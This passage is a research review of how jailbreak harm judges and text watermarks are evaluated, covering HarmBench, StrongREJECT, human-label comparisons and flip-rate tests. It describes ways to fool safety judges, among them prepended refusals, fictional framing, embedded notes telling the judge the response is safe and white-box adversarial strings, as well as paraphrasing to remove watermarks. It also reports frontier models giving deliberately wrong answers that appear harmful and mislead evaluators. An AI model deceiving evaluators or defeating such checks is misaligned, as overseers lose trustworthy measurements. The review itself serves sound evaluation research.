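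This retest doesn't show what results a stronger judge would give. Prometheus had an F1 of only 66.7% in the Sandcastles benchmark, and Li and colleagues did not have independent people rate the texts. They did screen the outputs with simple rules and an AI coding assistant, and found that 20 of the many thousands of outputs counted as successes were not valid text.

A single rewrite of the whole text by a language model worked better than the random walk. It removed 87% of the detected watermarks, and 69% of all outputs met both conditions. A single rewrite does not rely on a judge along the way, so errors of judgement cannot accumulate. A weak judge therefore hinders the random walk in particular, and its failure is little evidence of how well watermarks resist attacks in general.

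Stronger models can make this kind of rewriting more effective. In *VOW* (2026), none of the tested watermarks remained reliably detectable after GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrased the texts. This fits the prediction by Zhang and colleagues that better models would favour the attacker, but it doesn't test their theorem, which assumes that the attacker's models are weaker than the watermarked one. An attacker with an unwatermarked model that writes equally well could use it to write the text from scratch.

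Watermarks are improving too. *SAMark* (2026) describes a watermark that puts its signal in the meaning of the text instead of the exact words. In one comparison, more aggressive paraphrasing lowered its detection rate by 5.4 percentage points and an older watermark's by 21.8. A language model judged the quality of the watermarked text, so the claim that the watermark doesn't harm the writing again depends on a learned judge.

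For computer programs, an attacker may not need a learned judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disappearing Ink* that the theorem's perfect judge cannot exist for code, because no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it behaves as requested. An attacker might still manage with a judge that works for the program at hand. *Disappearing Ink* instead considers rule-based changes that preserve a program's behaviour, such as renaming its variables consistently. It proves a similar result for watermarks based on short sequences of tokens, assuming that these changes leave no trace of the watermark's signal. In its experiments, detectors did little better than chance on the altered programs. Ordinary prose has no comparable rules that guarantee equal quality, so an attack that changes it step by step still needs a judge.

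## Harm judges in jailbreak evaluations, checked against human labels

Companies train chatbots to refuse requests for help with things like fraud, malware and weapons. Jailbreakers try to get round this training, usually by disguising or rewording the request. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of harmful requests with a standard procedure for testing attacks. The paper contrasts jailbreaking, where any input is allowed as long as the chatbot produces the harmful output, with older work on perturbations, where the altered input had to keep its meaning.

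Harm judges therefore assess sameness in the output instead of the input. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes the process in three steps. An attack turns a harmful request q into a prompt p, the chatbot answers p with a response r, and the harm judge gives a verdict on the pair (q, r). The judge must decide whether r carries out q, although the chatbot may never have seen q in its original form. For example, if the attack hides the request in fiction, the chatbot may return working instructions or just a story.

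### How the judges work

The earliest judges were lists of refusal phrases, and any response that contained none of them counted as a successful jailbreak. Mazeika and colleagues found that under this kind of rule, the success rate could change by up to 30% depending on how much text the chatbot was allowed to write.

Four kinds of learned judge have since become common:

- Llama Guard, from Meta, is a moderation model that checks whether a text falls into a list of harmful categories.
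- The HarmBench classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B that its developers trained to decide whether a response is an instance of a particular harmful behaviour.
- Prompted language models, such as GPT-4, receive the request, the response and a set of instructions for scoring.
- StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced, uses a more detailed set of instructions. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. There is also a small model trained to reproduce these scores.

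StrongREJECT rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response that is fully specific but only half convincing gets 0.75.

The table gives the results that HarmBench and StrongREJECT reported. The first column of figures is the share of responses on which a judge agreed with HarmBench's human labels. The other columns compare each judge with StrongREJECT's human ratings, which run from 0 to 1. They give the judge's average overestimate of harm and how well its ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking.

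| Judge | Agreement, HarmBench data | Average overestimate, StrongREJECT data | Rank correlation, StrongREJECT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 69.9% | 0.48 | −0.39 |
| Llama Guard | 66.9% | – | – |
| Language model with the PAIR prompt | 88.4% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | 93.2% | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, detailed instructions | – | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | – | −0.02 | 0.90 |

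The 93.2% accuracy reported for HarmBench's classifier is probably somewhat too high. It was measured on about 600 labelled responses, and Mazeika and colleagues had tuned a GPT-4 prompt to do well on those same responses before training the classifier to imitate GPT-4. They repeated the training 15 times, tracking accuracy on the same set as it rose. They had also used a classifier's verdicts to choose the responses, and the paper doesn't report how often the human labellers agreed with one another.

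In a separate check closer to the question of sameness, Mazeika and colleagues paired each request with a harmful response to a different request, so that the text was harmful but didn't do what was asked. The HarmBench classifier classified 93.4% of these pairs correctly, compared with 78.7% for GPT-4 and 72.8% for Llama Guard. Llama Guard's result is unsurprising, since moderation models are designed to detect harmful content, not to check whether a response answers a particular request.

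To test StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses and took the median rating for each. The published averages imply that the raters judged about three-quarters of the responses completely harmless. On the rest, StrongREJECT's scores were off by 0.20 on average, barely better than an older GPT-4 prompt, which was off by 0.21. Its overall advantage came mainly from recognising worthless responses, which the older prompts often scored as harmful.

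### Trying to help and actually helping

These judges use different definitions of a successful jailbreak. HarmBench counts a response if the model clearly tried to fulfill the request, even if it failed. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to separate a model's safety training from its general ability. StrongREJECT's standard is whether the response would help an attacker, and a program that doesn't run would not help. StrongREJECT instructed its human raters to imagine they were the attacker.

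The next table applies three standards to hypothetical responses.

| Response | No refusal phrase | Clear attempt | Useful to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, happy to help!" and nothing else | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Abuse that ignores the question | Success | Failure | Failure |
| A detailed malicious program with a fatal bug | Success | Success | Partial success at most |
| A warning, then correct instructions | Depends on the warning | Success | Success |

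Souly and colleagues call successes of the first kind "empty jailbreaks". An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and printed the beginning of one alarming answer. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, they got complete answers that contained little more than advice to make a plan, gather materials, build the device and test it.

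The researchers suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more compliant. An ordinary chatbot may give a low-quality answer because of its safety training, so they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests anyway. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in other chatbots tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 harmless multiple-choice questions, which it had no reason to refuse. This is good evidence that many jailbreaks reduce a model's ability, but some that use another language model to rewrite the request still produced useful answers.

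The choice of standard can also change conclusions about models. For most requests, Mazeika and colleagues found no link between a model's size and its robustness within a model family. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, they used a stricter rule, comparing the output with the protected work. Attacks succeeded relatively rarely under this rule, but more often on the largest models. They suggest that smaller models look safer because they can't reproduce the text.

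*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports the same gap between willingness and ability in models retrained by reinforcement learning to accept harmful requests. The models gave answers that appeared to fulfil requests whether or not they could, and they almost always made up information about things that don't exist. A little further training greatly reduced this fabrication while largely preserving their harmful compliance.

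Defences can also produce empty answers. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the defended models gave fewer harmful answers, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses in the selected versions. Instead, the models changed the subject, produced broken text or seemed to comply without giving usable instructions. A judge that checked only for explicit refusals would have counted nearly all of these responses as successful attacks.

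People may also agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reasons. For the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses. Their reliability score was 0.88 for whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.54 for whether it legitimised harm and 0.63 for whether it enabled harm. If a benchmark used only one of those narrower questions, its human labels would be a much less reliable standard for checking its judge.

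### Accuracy close to chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* disputes that harm judges are good enough for routine use, as published results for several of them had suggested by early 2026. Its human study compared four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on responses from Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and Qwen-3-32B. The study used 100 requests from HarmBench and five attacks, one of which sent the unchanged request several times.

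People rated each response from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. As in HarmBench, they rated willingness to comply, so a response with false instructions could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the results.

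For the main comparison, Schwinn and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack, 2,746 in all, so random guessing would be right half the time. On unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. The researchers describe the judges' average performance as only slightly better than a coin flip.

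A judge might have low accuracy only because its cut-off for "harmful" is in the wrong place. To rule this out, Schwinn and colleagues also calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on any cut-off. A perfect judge would get 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, so moving the cut-off would have helped very little.

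The judge's errors changed the ranking of attacks in one comparison. Best-of-N had the highest success rate before human review, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision. This is consistent with Best-of-N making many attempts per request, since each attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one.

### Which responses did people label?

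The coin-flip result applies to an unusual set of responses. People labelled only responses that the small StrongREJECT model had scored above 0.5, so the set contains few plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge.

StrongREJECT had classified every response in the set as harmful, so it would score exactly 50% on the balanced version, however accurate it was on responses in general. Another judge that tended to make the same mistakes would also score near 50%, so the result partly measures how much the judges' errors overlap.

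Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 responses, and 840 are plain refusals that the judge labels correctly. The other 160 are contested, and the judge labels 88 of them (55%) correctly. Its overall accuracy is then 92.8%, even though its accuracy on the contested responses is close to chance.

This still doesn't fully reconcile the study with HarmBench's 93.2%. A classifier had marked about half of HarmBench's validation responses as harmful. The final classifier made 41 errors on the whole set, so if it marked about 300 responses as harmful, at least 86% of those verdicts were right. Either the newer study's responses were harder to judge, or its labellers applied the standard differently.

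StrongREJECT's precision is difficult to determine from the paper because the published counts and percentages conflict. The paper lists 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, which is the wrong way round. It also reports that the number of responses falls steadily from rating 1 to rating 5. If so, the three harmful ratings can cover at most three-fifths of the responses, which rules out 78%. The counts are therefore probably right and the percentages swapped, although the paper also describes the set as relatively balanced.

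On that reading, people rejected almost four in five of the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. A likely explanation is that genuine successes were rare and the attacks made many attempts, so even a low rate of false alarms produced more false successes than real ones. The difference between the two definitions of harm is a less likely explanation, because a response specific and convincing enough to help an attacker should nearly always show willingness to comply as well.

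The selection also means that the study has little evidence about successful jailbreaks that judges missed. It could show where the other four judges missed harm that StrongREJECT had caught, but not how much harm StrongREJECT itself missed. A chatbot would have looked safe if it phrased harmful answers in a way that StrongREJECT scored low.

All four judges are also specialised systems from 2024. The study didn't test a current frontier model with detailed scoring instructions, so the paper's title, which refers to "LLM judges", is broader than its experiments.

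Still, the contested responses matter most for a published success rate, because it counts flagged responses. Adding thousands of correctly judged refusals does not make those flags more reliable. The study's selection is a reasonable way to find out how many of StrongREJECT's reported successes were real, though it is a poor way to measure a judge's overall accuracy.

### When judges agree with each other

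Researchers often use several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Schwinn and colleagues tested this with a score for how far the judges agreed about a response. If p is the share of judges that call the response harmful, the score is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. For several of the 100 requests, the average score was close to 1 even though the judges were mostly wrong.

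The researchers also checked each judge's accuracy on the responses that the other three had got wrong. For three of the four judges, accuracy on these responses was between 17% and 30%, compared with between 51% and 59% overall. If the judges' errors were independent, the two figures would have been about the same for each judge. Averaging the four judges' scores didn't produce a clear relationship with the human ratings.

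HarmBench's data contain an earlier sign of shared errors. Mazeika and colleagues trained a second classifier for researchers to use while developing attacks. It had a different base model from the main classifier, but both learned from GPT-4's verdicts. They report that the main classifier made 41 errors and the second made 51, and that both misjudged 26 of the same responses. If the errors were unrelated, we would expect fewer than five in common. They considered the two classifiers distinct enough to keep the final test valid, but an attack developed to fool one would have a good chance of fooling the other.

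Judges also disagree with one another a good deal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts on the same responses, and warns against treating any one judge's success rate as the truth. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% for the same two chatbots. The judges' agreement with people also depended on which chatbot had written the responses, as it did in the study by Schwinn and colleagues.

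### Studies in which judges matched people

Other studies have found that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The table shows three of them: *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) and *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026).

| Study | Responses | Judge | Agreement between judge and people | Agreement between people |
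|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rainbow Teaming* | 100 | GPT-4 | 81% | 83% |
| *Rainbow Teaming* | 100 | Llama Guard | 78% | 83% |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | 100 | GPT-4 | 92% | 93% |
| *Scenes as an Attack Surface* | 50 | GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 86–94% |

These samples are small, and most were random, so easy cases probably raised the agreement. In *Rainbow Teaming*, four of the paper's coauthors did the labelling, using the same list of harms as Llama Guard. But recognising refusals doesn't fully explain the judges' performance. The error rates in the second study imply that GPT-4 flagged 36 responses as successful jailbreaks and that the experts agreed on 33 of them. In the third, the judge flagged 36 of the 50 responses and people flagged 39, with three disagreements, so the judge missed three successes and flagged no false ones.

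The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a larger test on newer chatbots, which also checks for jailbreaks that the automated system missed. Its team labelled 400 responses from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, half of which the system had counted as jailbroken, and 200 random responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which attacks rarely broke. The system combines three judges and agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of the 600 responses. The labellers weren't experts in fields such as biology and chemistry, so they may have accepted some technical answers that don't work.

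Mu compared six judges on two sets of human labels. On the set that included refusals, StrongREJECT agreed with people on 89.5% of responses, the HarmBench classifier on 88.3%, and JADES, the best judge, on 92.3%. JADES splits a request into smaller questions and checks how well the response answers each one. Its developers also created the set with refusals, but JADES came first on the other set too.

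The second set had no refusals, and people accepted only 73 of its 330 responses as successful jailbreaks. Even without refusals, StrongREJECT agreed with people on 93.0% of the responses, compared with 77.9% for a judge that rejected everything. A simpler judge, which asks a language model for a single verdict, agreed with people on 85.5%, but its precision was 64.7%. These figures imply that it flagged about 85 responses as successful, including about 30 that people had rejected.

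*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) had a human annotator label 250 responses, deliberately including many that its judge had scored close to the cut-off. The judge and the annotator agreed on 80.0% of the 250, with a kappa of 0.594. This agreement rate is about the same as in *Rainbow Teaming*, lower than the 92% and 94% in the other two small studies, and well above chance. The paper also estimated what its four success rates would have been with human labels. None changed by more than about 7 percentage points, and the main rankings stayed the same.

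The coin-flip result therefore seems to be the bad end of a wide range. Schwinn and colleagues combined older judges with attacks that make many attempts, then labelled only the responses that one judge had flagged. A test with a stronger judge and one attempt per request may have much smaller errors. But its developers can't assume this from the judge's published accuracy, which was usually measured on other chatbots and attacks. A response's tone or framing can also affect some judges' verdicts.

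### Answers that are deliberately useless

A chatbot can also give a deliberately wrong answer that looks helpful. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some frontier models tend to do this rather than refuse, even when refusal is an option. Their answers sound harmful but contain subtle errors or are harmless in practice for some other reason. More capable models wrote such answers more convincingly. The tendency varied unpredictably, even within a model family, and the researchers found no clear cause.

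These answers fooled every judge in the study that worked from the response alone. Such errors would inflate the attack's success rate and might make a model look unsafe when it had protected the public. They can also mislead attackers, because an automated attack that relies on a judge may settle on a prompt that produces only convincing nonsense.

Detailed but false responses are harder to detect than empty jailbreaks, because detecting them requires knowing the subject or testing the instructions. StrongREJECT detects a lack of detail fairly well, but its scores for "specific" and "convincing" may rise as false responses become more plausible.

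Human labels don't necessarily exclude convincing but false answers. Under the standard that Schwinn and colleagues used, a false answer could count as harmful if the model appeared willing to help. Their labellers could therefore have accepted such answers, and correcting the success rate with their labels would leave the error in place. Souly and colleagues asked their raters to check facts with a search engine, which was practical because they had chosen requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. More specialised requests would need expert raters.

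Panfilov and colleagues had more success with the models' internal activations. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a particular pattern in those activations, and the probes reliably detected the dishonest answers. They checked this on questions with verifiable answers, and also used the probes to steer the models' behaviour. An outside tester would need access to the model's internals to do the same, which companies rarely give for their commercial chatbots.

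## Edits that leave the content intact but change a judge's verdict

Besides comparing a harm judge's verdicts with human labels, a tester can take a response that the judge classified correctly, change something that has no bearing on the harm, and see whether the verdict changes. The two versions have the same substance, so they should get the same verdict even if people disagree about where harm begins.

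The usual measure is the flip rate. For harmful responses, it is

flip rate = F / C,

where C is the number of harmful responses that the judge flagged before the edit, and F is the number of those that it calls safe afterwards. Each flip turns a real jailbreak into a missed success. Testers can also edit refusals, where a flip creates a false success. A low flip rate doesn't make a judge good, since a judge that flags everything never changes its verdict.

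### Harmless text around a harmful response

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) used 596 responses from HarmBench's human-labelled validation set. Gao kept the wording of each response and added one of four kinds of harmless text: a refusal in front, pleasantries before and after, a claim of educational purpose, or a fictional frame. The judges were the HarmBench classifier and three small language models instructed to grade harm. The table gives flip rates in per cent.

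| Judge | Harmful responses flagged before | Refusal | Pleasantries | Educational purpose | Fictional frame | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 38.9 | 18.3 | 31.4 | 41.1 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 83.0 | 46.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 87.5 | 68.8 | 81.2 | 56.2 | 100.0 |

The three prompted models flipped their verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, versus 3.4% for the classifier. But the 100% comes from only 16 responses, and a model with a true rate of 90% would flip on all 16 almost one time in five. That model had also missed about 250 of the 270 harmful responses before any edit. A judge that flags so few may have flagged even those only narrowly, so almost any addition could reverse its verdict. Adding pleasantries, which have nothing to do with safety, flipped up to 69% of verdicts.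 Gao didn't tune the judges' instructions, so these rates describe three small models with one set of instructions, and larger models could behave quite differently.

Two annotators reviewed 80 of the flipped responses and agreed that 75 were still harmful. On a second look, the other five were harmful too. All 80 still contained the harmful text word for word. In two of the five disagreements, the refusal in front of that text had misled one of the annotators, so people can make this mistake as well.

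The classifier did much worse in a white-box attack that added a short string to each response. The attack flipped 21 of 30 verdicts that the classifier had been confident about (70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 86%). It used little computing power, so a longer search would probably have flipped more. A search through ready-made framings, guided by the classifier's score, flipped only 1 of 15. Resisting simple additions is therefore weak evidence that a judge would resist an attacker who has its weights.

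### Commercial judges and their noise

A judge may also change its verdict when the input is unchanged, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, measured this baseline by giving most of their judges the same input three times. They then put nine kinds of text before or after 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals. The table shows the two additions with the largest effects on harmful responses, in per cent.

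| Judge | Refusal in front | Claim that the text is for a course | Disagreement on repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

These rates are far lower than Gao's. Only GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 changed their verdicts clearly more often than by chance, and they had different weaknesses. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did not, although it is a content-moderation model like Llama Guard 4, so a judge's type doesn't determine how robust it is. Some additions helped, such as a moralising comment at the end, which led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful responses that it had missed.

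Adding a refusal to the front of a response arguably changes its content, because the response now asserts something new. Zhou and colleagues therefore separated additions that make a new claim from pure commentary, such as a disclaimer. Pure commentary, which leaves the content intact, flipped only 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, while additions with new claims flipped 6.2% and 5.3%. People who checked 100 flips across the judges confirmed 90 as errors. In the other ten, the original label was wrong because the supposed refusal contained harmful content.

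The flip rate also varied by chatbot. Adding a refusal to the start of a response flipped GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 39% of the responses from Vicuna-13B and 26% of those from Llama 2, but only 8% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If every chatbot began its harmful answers with a refusal, this judge would favour some chatbots over others. The four chatbots are old, and about 60% of the responses stop mid-sentence, so the pattern may not hold for newer ones.

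### Changes of style and layout

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword 100 responses as bullet points, news reports and stories. People then relabelled the reworded versions, and their labels matched the original ones in at least 99% of cases. In a separate test, the researchers kept the original wording and added long passages of refusal and safety advice. The table gives the percentage of the 50 harmful responses that each judge missed.

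| Judge | Original | News report | Story | Safety text after | Safety text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 24 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 52 | 70 | 28 | 90 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 12 | 100 | 100 |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original responses but missed every harmful response when the safety text followed it. The HarmBench classifier, which withstood Gao's short additions, missed three times as many harmful responses when the researchers rewrote them as stories. It missed 94% of harmful responses when the researchers added a much longer safety text. Bullet points made little difference to any judge.

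The labels show that people still considered the stories harmful, but they don't show that the stories were as useful to an attacker as the originals. A literary retelling can obscure or omit practical detail, so a judge that applied StrongREJECT's standard might reasonably give some of them a lower score.

Eiras and colleagues also tested Selene Mini, a small general-purpose judge, on responses with a note telling the judge to treat them as safe. It missed 90% of the harmful responses and flagged 90% of the safe ones as harmful. The note seems to have reversed the judge's answers instead of making it more lenient.

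Layout can also affect a judge's verdict. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present a tool from the research organisation RAND that generates edited test cases for a judge. They used it to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. The score is the share of verdicts that match the expected label, averaged here over the four judges. FORTRESS is a benchmark on threats to national security and public safety.

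| Edit | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copies) | 68% | 83% |
| Changed spacing or indentation | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 77% | 65% |
| Change that reverses the correct verdict | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more damage than paraphrases, but that was true only on HarmBench, not on FORTRESS. Each benchmark also had only about ten original responses, so one or two could account for many of the differences. The judges got only 68% of the exact copies right on HarmBench, so most of their errors on edited responses can't be due to the edits.

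The last row tests the opposite requirement, that a judge should change its verdict when the substance changes. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, the researchers edited 16 records of an agent's actions so that they broke the scoring rules. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 in this test, judged 11 correctly, while the other three judges each got 14 right. A judge that does not respond to harmless edits may therefore also miss changes that matter, just as an image metric can be robust because it detects too little.

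Studies of paraphrase also disagree. Pinneri and Louizos, in *When Meaning Doesn't Matter*, report that moderation models often give quite different scores to paraphrases of the same response. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), however, tested models on finding the step at which an AI agent went wrong. Paraphrasing the faulty step changed accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 0.4 for the newer Claude Sonnet 5, over 285 records. That task is quite different from judging harm, and accuracy can stay steady even if individual verdicts change, because the changes can cancel out.

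### Apologies in side-by-side comparisons

In some safety evaluations, a judge decides which of two answers is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 models as judges. In one test, the judge compared an answer with a copy that differed only in beginning with an apology for being unable to help, so it should have called a tie. The measure is how often the judge preferred the apologetic copy minus how often it preferred the original.

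GPT-4 Turbo scored 97%, so it almost always chose the apology, and GPT-4o scored 83%. Command R scored −49%, so it tended to prefer the original, while the larger Command R Plus scored −2% and was almost unaffected. The direction of the bias depends on the model, so two papers that use different judges could have results biased in opposite directions.

A judge with no other basis for choosing may use an apology as a tie-breaker, which would exaggerate its importance. In the second, more realistic test, the judge compared answers from two different chatbots, and the researchers added the apology to all of one chatbot's answers. This changed that chatbot's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the answers changed win rates by up to 29 points, and longer wording with the same meaning changed them by no more than about 2.

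Agreement with people didn't predict which judges would be robust. Larger models agreed with human raters more often than smaller models from the same companies, but they weren't consistently less sensitive to irrelevant features. A judge can agree with people by relying on an irrelevant feature. For example, if most safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge that detects only apologies will do well on it.

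### Rewording the judge's own instructions

A judge can also give the same response a different verdict when only the judge's instructions change. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compared five wordings of the instructions for judges that assess quality, such as whether an answer is correct or a dialogue makes sense. It covered 825 combinations of dataset, type of judge, model and wording. People rated the wordings as largely equivalent.

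When five judge models each repeated the same task with identical instructions, their verdicts had a kappa of 0.89. With the five wordings of the instructions, the paper reports an overall kappa of 0.24, although the mean of its listed averages for eight types of judgement is 0.40. Ten people who rated responses under the same varied instructions had a kappa of 0.80. On either figure, the wording affected the models' verdicts much more than people's ratings.

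On questions with a reference answer, 43% of the models' rank positions changed from one wording to another, while on one dialogue task none did. None of the five wordings was consistently best, and their scores correlated with human ratings to about the same degree, so a researcher couldn't fix the problem just by finding the right wording.

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge of harmful responses, using 12 sets of instructions that all defined harm the same way. Six chatbots each answered HarmBench's 400 requests once. The measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the instructions. Even among instructions with the same structure and framing, it varied by up to 20.1 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the rate varied by only 2.1 points across all 12 sets.

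Most of this variation seems to come from requests for copyrighted text. The rate of harmful verdicts on those requests varied by 39.6 points across the 12 wordings, compared with at most 5.4 for any other category. When categories are weighted by their number of requests, copyright accounts for roughly four-fifths of the total variation. HarmBench's stricter rule for these requests avoids this problem. For other kinds of harm, Zhang's results suggest that this judge is much steadier than the overall figure implies. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which wording was most accurate.

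Smaller tests had similar results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), changing the judge's instructions reversed its usual preference in 5 of 20 cases. Gupta, Nair and colleagues kept 1,520 responses constant in *Context Over Content* and found that telling judges how a verdict would affect the tested model's future shifted their assessments.

Judges can also respond too little to a real change in their instructions. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 judges seldom changed their evaluations when a new definition of safety conflicted with the one they had learned. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four judges of AI agents reacted about as strongly to cosmetic rewrites of a safety policy as to real changes in it.

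### Reliance on surface cues

These edits probably work because judges learn which features usually accompany a safe response and rely on them even when the content is harmful. Refusals are the clearest case. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets that developers use to train moderation models. WildGuardMix contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "unharmful". In the other dataset, 99.4% of such refusals have that label. A model trained on such data can score well by treating any refusal as proof of safety.

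The researchers then added refusals to harmful responses, with neutral sentences as a control, and tested nine moderation models. The table gives the share of all harmful responses for which at least one of three added sentences changed the verdict to "unharmful".

| Model | Training data | Refusals | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | The other dataset | 21.7% | 5.0% |
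| GuardReasoner-8B | The other dataset | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | More varied safe responses | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | More varied safe responses | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The controls show that WildGuard reacts to refusals, not to added text in general. A fragment that refused nothing had no effect, an incomplete refusal changed 4.6% of verdicts, and a complete one changed 21.4%. Its sensitivity to refusals may explain why WildGuard missed every harmful response in the test by Eiras and colleagues, where the added safety text included a refusal.

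The link to training data is partly circumstantial, because these models also differ in other ways. A cleaner test would be to train the same model twice, once with harmful responses that contain refusals and once without. Smaller models were also more vulnerable, by 6 to 7 points on average in three families with a small and a large version. Refusals can't explain everything, since Gao's small judges also changed their verdicts in response to pleasantries.

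Sensitivity to instructions may instead arise because the model makes much the same assessment but fails to translate it into the required answer. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) describes a way to read a model's assessment from its internal activations. When the researchers negated the question or reversed the meaning of the answer options, the AUROC of the model's stated verdicts fell by 0.127, while that of the internal assessment fell by 0.024.

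### How much the remedies help

The measured effects of the remedies differ widely. They come from different judges and tests, so the rows in this table aren't directly comparable.

| Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated classifier in place of small prompted models | Flips after any of Gao's four additions | 57–100% | 3.4% |
| Instructions to grade only the content | GPT-4o-mini's flips after a refusal | 19.9% | 1.7% |
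| Majority of three repeated verdicts | GPT-4o-mini's flips after a refusal | 19.9% | 18.2% |
| Average over five wordings | Correlation with human ratings of quality | 0.42–0.49 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Switching off parts of the network | Moderation models' flips after refusals | 16.4% | 3.4% |

Better instructions are the easiest remedy, but Zhou and colleagues tested them on only one model. Their original instructions already told the judge to ignore tone and to flag harmful detail after a refusal, but a shorter version that focused on content worked far better. Wording affects other judges unpredictably, so a developer would need to repeat the test before relying on the same fix with another judge. Asking the judge for a verdict several times barely helps, because it makes the same mistake each time.

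Subasic and colleagues recommend accepting a score only when more than half of the wordings produce it. This raised the correlation with human ratings to as much as 0.63, but it discards the cases where no score has a majority, which are probably the hardest. When they kept those cases and gave them the average score, the method beat simple averaging on only one of three datasets.

A panel of different models can offset biases that point in opposite directions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose three judges partly for this reason, and the panel was less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the answers still affected its verdicts.

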